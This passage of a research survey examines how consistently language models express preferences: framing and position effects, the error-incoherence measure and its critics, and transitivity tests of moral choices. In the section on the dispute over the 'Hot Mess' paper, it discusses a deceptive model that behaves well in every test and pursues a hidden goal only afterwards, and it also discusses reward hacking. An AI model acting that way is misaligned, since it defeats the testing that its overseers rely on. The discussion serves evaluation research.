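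A stricter test of coherence is to describe the same risk either as a chance of gain or as a chance of loss. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) did this and found that models' advice differed more between the two descriptions than between repeated answers to the same one. The average difference stayed at 0.363 on the study's scale of risk-taking when conversational paraphrases replaced the fixed templates. So a model's advice can be stable under paraphrasing and still shift between the gain and loss descriptions. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent change to the prompt raised the share of answers choosing option B from 4.3% to 68.8%. Neither result fits a single stable ranking of the outcomes, provided the two descriptions convey the same information.

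### Models that always give the same answer

Perfect consistency across rewordings is easy to achieve. A model that always answers "A" has 100% agreement and a divergence of 0. A model that always gives each option a 50% probability also has a divergence of 0. Correlating fitted utilities would detect both models, because after averaging over option order, all outcomes would have equal utility and the correlation would be undefined. It would not detect a model that always picks the more pleasant-sounding outcome, since most rewordings don't change which outcome sounds more pleasant.

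A better test includes changes that should reverse the answer. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked each model whether it agreed that someone should take an action, and separately whether it agreed that the person should not. The second answer should be the opposite of the first, so a model that always says "disagree" gets the worst possible score on this test.

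Four small models, with one to four billion parameters, came fairly close to doing that. They agreed with "the person should act" 24% of the time and with "the person should not act" only 23% of the time. Rejecting both statements is coherent if the action is allowed but not required, but people who classified 198 responses sampled from the study found that position in only one. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as support for the action, so they report that apparent support jumps from 24% to 77%. They acknowledge that this overstates real support. The pattern looks more like a habit of disagreeing than a change of moral view.

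Most of the commercial models were more stable, but this is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the researchers also ran the small models differently and the sizes of many commercial models are not public. Reasoning had a clearer effect in one model, Grok 4.1, whose reasoning version was 57% less sensitive to the framing than the version without reasoning. Tosato's team found instead that reasoning made ratings on personality questionnaires vary more. But that comparison used a temperature of 0.6, so some of the extra variation may have come from random sampling rather than from the order of the questions.

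## Measuring how answers vary between repeated runs

Models can give different answers to the same question. In preference questions, this variation shows up as low decisiveness. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., January 2026) studies it in tasks with a correct answer. The paper measures the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs, as opposed to mistakes the model makes every time. This share is the model's error-incoherence. Because it is a share and not an amount, it can rise while the model becomes both more accurate and more consistent.

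The idea comes from the 2023 survey by Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors. In a footnote, he restated his hypothesis in statistical terms, saying that when a superintelligent AI fails to do what people want, the cause will mostly be unpredictable behaviour rather than reliable pursuit of some other goal. Only five people judged intelligence and six judged coherence, and the six often disagreed. Sohl-Dickstein had asked them, among other things, how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing "a single fixed utility function", which is closer to preference coherence than to error-incoherence.

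### Bias, variance and their ratio

Suppose a model answers a two-option question ten times and is right seven times. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.7. The bias is the distance between this average and the perfect score of 1, and its square is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance is the average squared distance of the individual scores from 0.7, which is 0.21. Together they make 0.30, the model's error rate. In general,

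error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, Hägele's team divides the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time. Statisticians usually apply this decomposition to a model trained several times. The team instead keeps one trained model and varies the random sampling and, in some tasks, the worked examples in the prompt.

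If squared bias falls from 0.16 to 0.01 and variance from 0.08 to 0.02 in a larger model, its error falls from 0.24 to 0.03. The larger model's answers vary less, but its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 33% to 67% because squared bias fell by a larger factor than variance.

On a single two-option question, error-incoherence has an even simpler relationship to accuracy. If the model is right with probability p, the squared error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so

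error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

If a model's accuracy on the question rises from 70% to 90%, its error incoherence therefore also rises by 20 percentage points. At 100% accuracy, the measure is undefined because there is no error left.

For a set of two-option questions, error-incoherence is the chance of getting a right answer if you pick one of the model's wrong answers at random and ask that question again. With more options, it also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. A model that is right half the time on a four-option question has an error-incoherence of 50% if it always makes the same mistake and 67% if it spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options.

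Preference questions have no correct answer, so the bias of a model's answers is undefined. Researchers can still measure how much the answers vary between runs, but they cannot say what share of the error comes from this variance.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The team ran its experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all with reasoning. It also trained its own small models for one synthetic task.

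| Task | Runs | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU, both multiple choice | 30 per question: ten sets of worked examples, three runs each | Missing the correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems | 30 per problem | Failing the tests of the repaired code |
| Safety questions, for example about being shut down | 30 per question | Departing from the answer labelled as aligned |
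| Synthetic optimization | One from each of 4,096 starting points | Ending away from the minimum |

For multiple-choice questions, the main results measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option, instead of using squared error. The proprietary models stated a probability for each option, which let them express uncertainty. A model that always reports 50% for each of two options has an error-incoherence of 0, because its error never varies. Under squared error, a model that picks between the two at random has an error-incoherence of 50%.

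Qwen3 answered with a letter. If the team scored each letter as a probability of almost 1 for that option, error-incoherence depends heavily on whether error is squared or logarithmic. For example, if Qwen3 gets a two-option question right 40% of the time, its error-incoherence is 40% with squared error and 67% with logarithmic error. If it is right 60% of the time, the figures are 60% and almost 100%. The team reports that the trends are qualitatively the same under both, but the levels are clearly not comparable.

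When the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length on the science and safety questions. It also rose on the software problems, where they measured length by counting actions. The slopes differed, and on the software problems o3-mini started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini started higher and rose less.

The safety results need more caution. For the multiple-choice version, the paper's plots leave out the question sets that showed no noticeable trend, so agreement among the remaining ones is weaker evidence. In an open-ended version, the team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far the answers spread. The spread generally grew with reasoning length. This comes close to measuring variation in preferences, but differences in wording can also increase the spread between answers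 that make the same decision. The paper's example, in which Sonnet 4 switches on almost every run between two answers about being disconnected, is one of the most variable cases in the data.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. Imran argues in an online comment that this result is expected, because models make more mistakes on complex tasks but there is no reason for them to become more consistently misaligned. But bias in these experiments includes every repeated mistake, whatever its cause. A model could repeat the same misconception every time it answers a hard physics question, which would lower its error-incoherence. This makes the result less obvious than Imran suggests, but also less relevant to misalignment.

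To control for difficulty, Hägele's team split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, but about the same average accuracy. This is possible because average accuracy doesn't determine error-incoherence. For example, a model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest has 50% accuracy and an error-incoherence of 0. If it is instead right half the time on every question, it also has 50% accuracy, but its error-incoherence is 50% or more.

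This comparison shows that difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes answers inconsistent. A model may reason for longer in runs where it doesn't clearly favor one option. Critics have also suggested that the questions themselves could produce the difference, because short plausible arguments may lead to only one or two of the options, while long ones can lead to more.

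The best evidence on causation comes from deliberately changing the amount of reasoning. When the team gave the models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made errors less consistent, error-incoherence should have risen. The team suggests that larger budgets give models more opportunity to backtrack and correct mistakes. To look for signs of this, the team counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. They found no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use went with higher error-incoherence.

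Small random differences early in a long answer could still make runs diverge, because each sampled token becomes part of the text that the rest of the answer builds on. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examines this in long factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the 14-billion-parameter version as a reference. At the first unsupported claim, the gap between the smaller model and the reference jumped. The smaller model's uncertainty halved within one token, but the gap lasted longer. Errors can therefore be quite consistent within a run even when they vary between runs.

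### Averaging several runs

Averaging the answers from several runs reduces error-incoherence too. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. In the earlier example with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02, averaging four runs would reduce error-incoherence from 67% to 33%, and averaging 32 would reduce it to 6%.

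Averaging independent answers reduces variance as a matter of arithmetic, so this result isn't specific to o4-mini. It does show that error-incoherence is a property of the whole system, not just the model inside it. The team notes that averaging is often impractical when an AI acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele's team studied the effect of size by comparing the Qwen3 models on MMLU questions. The team sorted the questions into equal groups by how long the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group, and it improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, but the team calls this trend noisy. Results on GPQA were similar.

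Error-incoherence rises with scale if squared bias falls faster than variance, and falls if variance falls faster. Suppose squared bias and variance both start at 0.10, and a tenfold increase in parameters halves the squared bias but cuts the variance by only 30%. The error falls from 0.20 to 0.12, and error-incoherence rises from 50% to 58%. If both continued to fall at these rates, error-incoherence would approach 100% as the error approached zero. In Qwen3, squared bias fell at similar rates in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

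Both trends could come from ordinary learning. The hypothetical models below answer ten easy and ten hard questions, each with two options.

| Questions | Model | Chance of the right answer | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 80% on nine, 10% on one | 0.27 | 0.153 | 57% |
| Easy | Large | 100% on nine, 10% on one | 0.09 | 0.009 | 10% |
| Hard | Small | 10% on all ten | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10% |
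| Hard | Large | 50% on all ten | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |

On the easy questions, the larger model no longer makes occasional errors, only the one it repeats across runs. On the hard questions, it has gone from being consistently wrong to being right half the time. It is at least as accurate as the smaller model on every question, and these changes could occur without its goals becoming more or less stable.

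Other evidence supports this picture for easy tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on maths problems that they almost always solve, changing only the numbers in a fixed template. The remaining failures were concentrated on a few values and tended to recur when the model tried again. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce errors that recur. Hägele and colleagues assume that the key has no mistakes, so a model that always gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key would appear to have pure bias. The fewer errors a model makes, the larger the share of its measured errors that come from mistakes in the key.

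Sorting the questions by the 32-billion-parameter model's own reasoning length may also exaggerate the contrast. Models tend to be less consistent on questions they reason about for longer, so this sorting tends to put questions that the 32-billion-parameter model answers inconsistently in the hard group and those it answers consistently in the easy group. That would make it look more error-incoherent than the smaller models on hard questions and less so on easy ones. Reasoning lengths correlate across the Qwen3 sizes, which limits the problem, but sorting by a model from outside the comparison would be better.

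The team repeated the analysis on two older families that don't reason by default, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with size for Gemma but not for Llama. When a model gave no readable answer, the team assigned equal probability to every option, so a model that never gave a readable answer would have an error-incoherence of 0. If smaller models fail this way more often, some of the rise with size could come from larger models formatting their answers better.

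In all these results, model size matters less than reasoning length. When the researchers sorted each Qwen3 model's GPQA questions by the length of its reasoning, the levels and slopes were nearly the same at every model size.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent AI agents are between runs without dividing by their error. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order, and their final outcomes were only modestly consistent. Even frontier models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. The use of a ratio therefore does not fully explain the slow progress in consistency.

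### Small models that imitate an optimizer

Hägele's clearest result on size comes from models trained only to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The team generated 20,000 paths with a hand-written optimizer and trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step, written out as digits. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each starting point, using its own earlier predictions as input.

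Larger models ended closer to the minimum, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Some of the smallest models stopped making progress partway through, which reduced their variance.

Variance in this experiment means something different from variance in the others. The team ran these models at temperature 0, so a model follows the same path every time it starts from the same point. The variance comes from differences between starting points. For example, a model that always stops early misses the goal and ends up in a different place for each start. Averaging repeated runs from one point would not remove this error, because every run would be identical.

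### The dispute over what follows

The paper drew heavy criticism on the forum LessWrong. The most detailed critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), objects first to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent works against itself or has no clear aim, and readers will naturally assume that a finding about incoherence means this. The paper's measure has little to do with that meaning, since it counts a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer as perfectly coherent.

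RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its very high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would change between runs and over time.

That reply does not hold in general. Suppose a model does the right thing in 999 runs out of 1,000 and carries out a harmful plan in the other one, and that the plan is the same whenever it fails. Its squared bias is 0.000001 and its variance is about 0.001, nearly the numbers in RobertM's example, so its error-incoherence is 99.9% despite the identical failures. When failures are rare, the measure is close to 100% whether or not the failures resemble each other.

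RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about the evidence on size. RobertM says that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and considers the upward trends in Qwen3 to be noise. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of the three settings in the paper's main figure on size show a robust rise in incoherence, while the third is mixed. Those two settings are the imitation optimizers and the 2023 survey, which records people's opinions about a different kind of coherence. Only the mixed setting measures actual language models, so RobertM's reading is closer to the evidence on this point. But Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed task, is well supported.

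RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about how much small experiments can reveal about much more capable AI. RobertM argues that the small imitation optimizers fail because they lack ability, rather than because they are inclined to pursue the wrong goal, and that they provide almost no evidence about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the errors of more capable AI better than thought experiments do, since scaling laws have often held from toy systems up to capable models. But even a reliable trend in the ratio would not show what causes the bias and the variance.

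One reasonable argument links the ratio to misalignment. A very capable model with a wrong goal should usually find the best way to pursue it and do so every time, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against such a goal. This argument works only if the model reveals the goal during testing. Sohl-Dickstein says that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But if the model behaved well in every test and pursued its own goal only afterwards, the tests would record no error from that goal, and any measured error would come from honest mistakes.

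Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They assume that the second part was negligible in these tasks. They expect it to dominate as the other errors shrink if developers train a capable model on a badly chosen objective. The model would then fail consistently. For this reason, they recommend more work on reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

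Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. In a reply to RobertM, they conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. They distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppiness in the accompanying blog post, and the team revised it. They changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", and now describe the link between incoherence and longer tasks as their most robust finding. They also added a warning that their method reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. The revised paper often uses "error-incoherence", though its abstract still uses "incoherence".

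Another critic accepts the finding about long tasks but argues that the measure combines several kinds of failure. An agent might lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and still make a bad choice because of its values. The critic suggests one test that repeats the important information just before the decision, and another that gives the agent a way to ask for more. Failures that disappear in the first test would come from losing track of information, and those that disappear in the second would come from not looking for what was needed. Failures that remain in both tests would point to the agent's values.

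Hägele's data can't separate these causes, but the critic's third kind should often appear as bias, because an agent with badly chosen values may make the same choice every time. An agent that forgets its instructions in some runs could have high error-incoherence even though its ranking of outcomes is perfectly stable.

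## Position effects and what averaging over them hides

A model can choose the same option on every run and still choose the other one when the options swap places. If it always answers "A", repeated runs in either order show no variation, but its choice changes from the horse to the kayak when the kayak becomes option A.

*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that the models it tested generally failed this check, and recent models still fail it often. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models judged 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner each time. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%.

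Averaging over both orders, the usual remedy for position effects, also makes preferences look weaker. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between texts, some of them written by language models. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written itself, position decided 72% of the choices. The model favoured its own description 83% of the time when it picked the same text in both orders, but only 63% of the time over all the choices.

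### "Always pick A" as a sign of indifference

In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues argue that position effects don't show a lack of meaningful preferences. A model that is indifferent but must answer "A" or "B" may settle on one letter, as a person might. In a small sample of close calls, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders then gives each option 50%, which is the right figure for an indifferent model.

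Their main example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money.

| Sum of money | Car listed second | Car listed first |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | "B" (the car) | "A" (the car) |
| $3,000 | "A" (the money) | "A" (the car) |
| $10,000 | "A" (the money) | "B" (the money) |

The $1,000 and $10,000 questions are controls, and GPT-4o's answers to them are good evidence that it reads the options. If it ignored the options, it would have answered "A" all six times.

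They are weaker evidence of indifference, which is a very narrow condition. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. The controls change the sum by a factor of three or more, so they can't show whether it does. Suppose it answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and also at $3,500. If it prefers $3,500 to $2,500, it can't be indifferent between the car and both sums. The car and the money might be incomparable for it, or it might have a slight preference that is outweighed by its tendency to answer "A". Small changes to the sum would help distinguish these cases. Researchers can also offer a neutral answer, as *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) does.

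Mazeika's team also found that, across a wide range of models, utilities fit the choices much better after order averaging, and called this strong evidence for the indifference explanation. It is weaker evidence than the controls. When a model's answers depend only on position, order averaging gives 50%, whether the model is indifferent, can't compare the options, has a slight preference or ignores the question. Averaging therefore removes variation that a single utility per outcome can't predict, so the fit should improve whatever the cause. The improvement does show that a predictable pattern remains once the position effect cancels out.

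Removing a position effect doesn't guarantee a better measurement. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) asked models to judge answers on a five-point scale and varied the order in which the prompt listed the grades. Different models favoured different positions, even with the same prompts. Balancing the orders automatically removed this bias, but it detectably improved agreement with human ratings in only 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the models with the strongest bias.

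In an online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, one reader argued that if the order of the options often matters more than their content, the preferences must be weak at best. Another replied that order is one of many sources of variation, that the Thurstone model already allows for such variation, and that it shrinks with scale. The reply is partly right, because a position effect of constant strength acts like extra noise once the orders are averaged. But the chart cited for that trend shows how much utilities differ between models, not how much one model's choices vary.

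In a separate exchange, a critic wondered what would happen if, instead of averaging over positions, researchers estimated the value of being in the favoured position along with the value of each outcome. Mazeika replied with the indifference argument, which the critic said made a lot of sense. The critic also noted that one difficulty with the proposal is that a model may favour different positions in different questions.

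*DIAL* (2026) has since done something similar for models that judge responses. It fits a Bradley-Terry model with one extra number, b, for how strongly a judge favours the response shown first. If s(x) and s(y) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y) + b)) when x comes first

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y) − b)) when x comes second

Setting b to zero gives the choice probability without the position effect. This recovers slight preferences that order averaging would push towards 50%. But each judge gets only one b, so the method doesn't solve the problem the critic noted.

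### How averaging changes measured coherence

These formulas show how much a position effect can change the measures of coherence. In the table below, a model ranks the horse 2 points above the kayak and the kayak 2 points above the $10. The columns differ only in b, which is 0 on the left and 3 on the right. All the figures are averages over both orders.

| | No position effect | Strong position effect |
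|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 88% | 63% |
| Kayak over $10 | 88% | 63% |
| Horse over $10 | 98% | 87% |
| Average distance from 50% | 41 points | 21 points |
| Chance of a cycle | 3% | 17% |

The model's values for the three options are the same in both columns, but the position effect makes it look half as decisive and produces about six times as many cycles. If more capable models have weaker position effects, their measured coherence will rise even if their preferences stay the same. This may explain part of the trend in *AI Revealed Preferences*, which weakened when the models with strong position effects were removed.

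Averaging can also make preferences look more coherent than they were in either order. Suppose a model gives these choice probabilities for three options x, y and z:

| | Original order | Swapped order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| y over z | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| x over z | 10% | 94% | 52% |
| Majority choices | Cycle | Cycle in the other direction | Ranking: x, y, z |
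| Chance of a cycle | 73% | 60% | 25% |

The majority choices form a cycle in both orders, but the averages over the two orders are transitive. These averages are also indecisive, with the same cycle rate as coin flips. Averaging alone therefore can't produce choices that are both decisive and nearly free of cycles. An average can exceed 75% only if the model favours the same option in both orders.

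Averaging over the two orders could have hidden only a limited number of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. If the majority choices for a set of three options form a cycle in even one order, the averaged probabilities for that set must have a cycle rate of at least 6.25%. The largest models had average rates below 1% across the measured sets, so at most 16% of those sets could have contained such a cycle.

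In other cases, averaging recovers a ranking that a position effect hid. Suppose a model ranks x 0.4 points above y and y 0.4 points above z, and favours the first position with b = 1. The original order lists x before y, y before z, and z before x. The model then picks x over y 80% of the time, y over z 80% and x over z 45%, which is a cycle. In the swapped order, the figures are 35%, 35% and 86%, which is a cycle in the other direction. The averages are 58%, 58% and 65%, which match the model's true ranking of x first, y second and z third.

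Therefore, when both orders are cyclic but their average is transitive, we can't tell from this alone whether averaging created the ranking or uncovered it. One way to find out is to convert the probabilities to log-odds and compare the two orders. A constant position effect produces the same gap between orders for every pair, 2 in this example. In the earlier table, the gaps are 3.6, 3.6 and 4.9, so a single value of b can't explain them.

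### Three tests of moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and four co-authors tested whether models' moral choices fit a ranking, before and after averaging. They used seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described two violations, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse, and asked which was morally worse.

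Seven principles make 21 pairs. The team wrote these pairs at six levels of severity, with different violations at each level, and presented each pair in both orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The models answered "1" or "2" without reasoning first, and the team read the probabilities of the two answers directly.

The team applied three tests to each set:

- The weak utility model requires one ranking that fits at least 50% of the choices in every pair.
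- The high certainty model raises that threshold to 90%.
- The general random utility model allows several rankings. The model may draw one at random for each question, provided that some fixed mixture of rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities exactly.

The random utility test works by limiting how much the rankings can conflict. Suppose a model picks the horse over the kayak 80% of the time and the kayak over the $10 70% of the time. At least 50% of the rankings it draws must then put the horse above the kayak and also the kayak above the $10. Those rankings put the horse above the $10 as well, so the model must pick the horse over the $10 at least 50% of the time. In general,

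P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1

Checking every set of three in this way is enough for up to five options. Seven options must meet further conditions, so the team used software to search for a suitable mixture of all 5,040 possible rankings.

Any set that passes the high certainty test also passes the weak utility test, but a set can pass the random utility test while failing both of the others, or fail it while passing both. If a model picks x over y and y over z 60% of the time but x over z only 40%, its majority choices form a cycle, so it fails the weak utility test. It still passes the random utility test because a mixture of rankings can produce these figures, just as voters with consistent views can produce a cyclic majority. If the three figures are instead 99%, 99% and 95%, the model passes the high certainty test but fails the random utility test, which requires at least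 98% for x over z.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All models | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

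The 60% pass rate on the weak utility test is far above chance. If a model settled all 21 pairs by coin flips, its majority choices would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time. The 22% pass rate on the random utility test is harder to interpret, because the test is exact and a decisive model can fail it by a very small margin. One of GPT-5.2's sets passes at 90% certainty but still fails the random utility test. A measure of how far each set is from passing would be more informative.

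### Rankings that reverse with the order

Swapping the order changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level (87%). It changed the weak utility test's result in eight combinations and the random utility test's result in five.

The 87% combines trivial changes with extreme ones. At the highest severity level, GPT-5.2's two rankings differ only in the order of sanctity and authority, which is one pair out of 21. Grok's two rankings at the same level disagree on 20 of the 21 pairs. In the original order, Grok ranks a man blocking his wife from leaving home as the worst violation and an American ambassador joking about the stupidity of Americans as the least bad. In the swapped order, those two trade places. Gemini's two rankings at the fifth level also disagree on 20 pairs, as do Llama's.

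When the rankings disagree on a pair, the model has favoured the same number, "1" or "2", in both orders. Grok therefore did so on 20 of 21 pairs. The swapped version is also the only one of Grok's 12 sets to pass the high certainty test, so a set can pass the strictest test even when position largely determines the ranking. In the extreme case, if researchers took all the pairs from one list and always showed the earlier item first, a model that always answered "1" would pass with a perfect ranking that matched the order of the list.

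### What the averages show

The team then averaged each model's 12 sets. On these averages, four of the five models passed both the weak utility test and the random utility test, and Llama failed both. The four models also had similar rankings, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the random utility test on its averages even though none of its separate sets did. Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created an illusory structure rather than revealing an existing one.

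The study shows that an average can pass the random utility test when the sets it combines fail, partly because averaging tends to pull probabilities towards 50%, where the test is easy to pass. With three options, for example, any set of probabilities between one third and two thirds passes. Averaging sets that already pass always gives a set that passes, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings. None of the averages passed the high certainty test, including GPT-5.2's, although half of its separate sets did, which is consistent with averaging pulling probabilities towards 50%.

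The weak utility test has no such guarantee, and averaging can destroy a ranking as well as create one. In the paper's example, the probabilities of x over y, y over z and x over z are 90%, 60% and 90% in one set, and 20%, 90% and 0% in another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle.

The averaged rankings are less clearly illusory. The paper says that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of their separate sets, but in its appendix, GPT-5.2's ranking at the fourth severity level is identical to its averaged ranking, in both orders. The averaged rankings of DeepSeek and Grok each differ from the ranking in one of their separate sets by a single swap of neighbouring principles. At least for these models, the averages resemble rankings already in the data.

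The averages also combine six severity levels with two orders, so they don't isolate the effect of order averaging. A model might reasonably rank the principles differently when the violations differ. Averaging only the two orders at each level would give 30 sets and a more direct test. The published probabilities would let other researchers run this test and check whether a constant position effect explains the gaps between orders.

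Testing each order separately doesn't remove position effects, because they still influence every answer. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity even with the wording and presentation order held fixed, and concluded that order effects could not explain them. But a constant position effect can produce such violations within one order, as in the example with b = 1. The violations the paper found after pooling both orders are better evidence, because a constant position effect can't produce those, although one that varies between pairs could.

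### Earlier tests with merged orders

Wasson's team took its method of reading answer probabilities from a forthcoming paper by Song, Jennings and Stober. An earlier study by Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used repeated sampling instead. The researchers had ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They used five sets of five gambles and wrote the amounts and probabilities in six different ways. They asked every question ten times in each order and merged the answers from both orders before testing.

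The choices were mostly transitive. Out of 600 tests, half for the weak utility model and half for the random utility model, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation. Ten of the 11 were tests of the random utility model. All 11 came from models with chat or instruction training, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The contrast with the moral choices fits the idea that merging orders hides violations, but the studies differ in other ways. Song and colleagues counted a violation only when the answers favoured an unrestricted model by a factor of more than about three. With 20 answers per pair, that threshold would usually miss small violations, whereas the test on moral choices counts violations of any size. Gambles with similar payoffs may also be easier to rank than moral violations. Testing the two orders of the gamble data separately would show how much the merging matters.

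### Position lock and real neutrality

Won, Jang and Kim (2026) argue in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that order averaging makes a low decisiveness score impossible to interpret. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, such as loyalty against fairness, and collected 20 answers per dilemma in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Its choice probability after averaging was exactly 50%, the same as for a model evenly torn between the two options.

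The researchers call a dilemma position-locked if the model's most common letter is the same in both orders. A model that picked letters at random would be locked about 34% of the time, or on roughly six of the 18 dilemmas. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18, both significantly more than chance. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which could be chance.

These were also the three least decisive models. Across all nine, decisiveness and the share of locked dilemmas correlated at −0.986, but Won and colleagues point out that this is mostly arithmetic. A locked dilemma has a choice probability near 50%, so it adds almost nothing to the decisiveness score. Comparing locked dilemmas with the others is more informative. Opus's decisiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 on its locked dilemmas, 0.62 on the others and 0.34 overall.

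The researchers first asked the questions through a subscription client for the Claude models and an agent program for DeepSeek. They then repeated them through the developers' direct interfaces, with reasoning off and on. DeepSeek returned no answers through its direct interface with reasoning off.

| Model | Measure | Original software | Direct, reasoning off | Direct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
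| Claude Opus 4.8 | Decisiveness | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Locked dilemmas | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Decisiveness | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Locked dilemmas | 9 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Decisiveness | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Locked dilemmas | 18 of 18 | – | 4 of 18 |

If a locked answer means indifference, Opus is indifferent about many of these dilemmas when run through one program but has clear preferences about them when run through another. That is possible, but its indifference would then depend on the program as well as the model. Won's team treats the results with reasoning only as evidence that the original scores were not measuring values, not as the models' true values. Slightly improving one option in the locked dilemmas would test the indifference explanation more directly, but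 the team did not try this.

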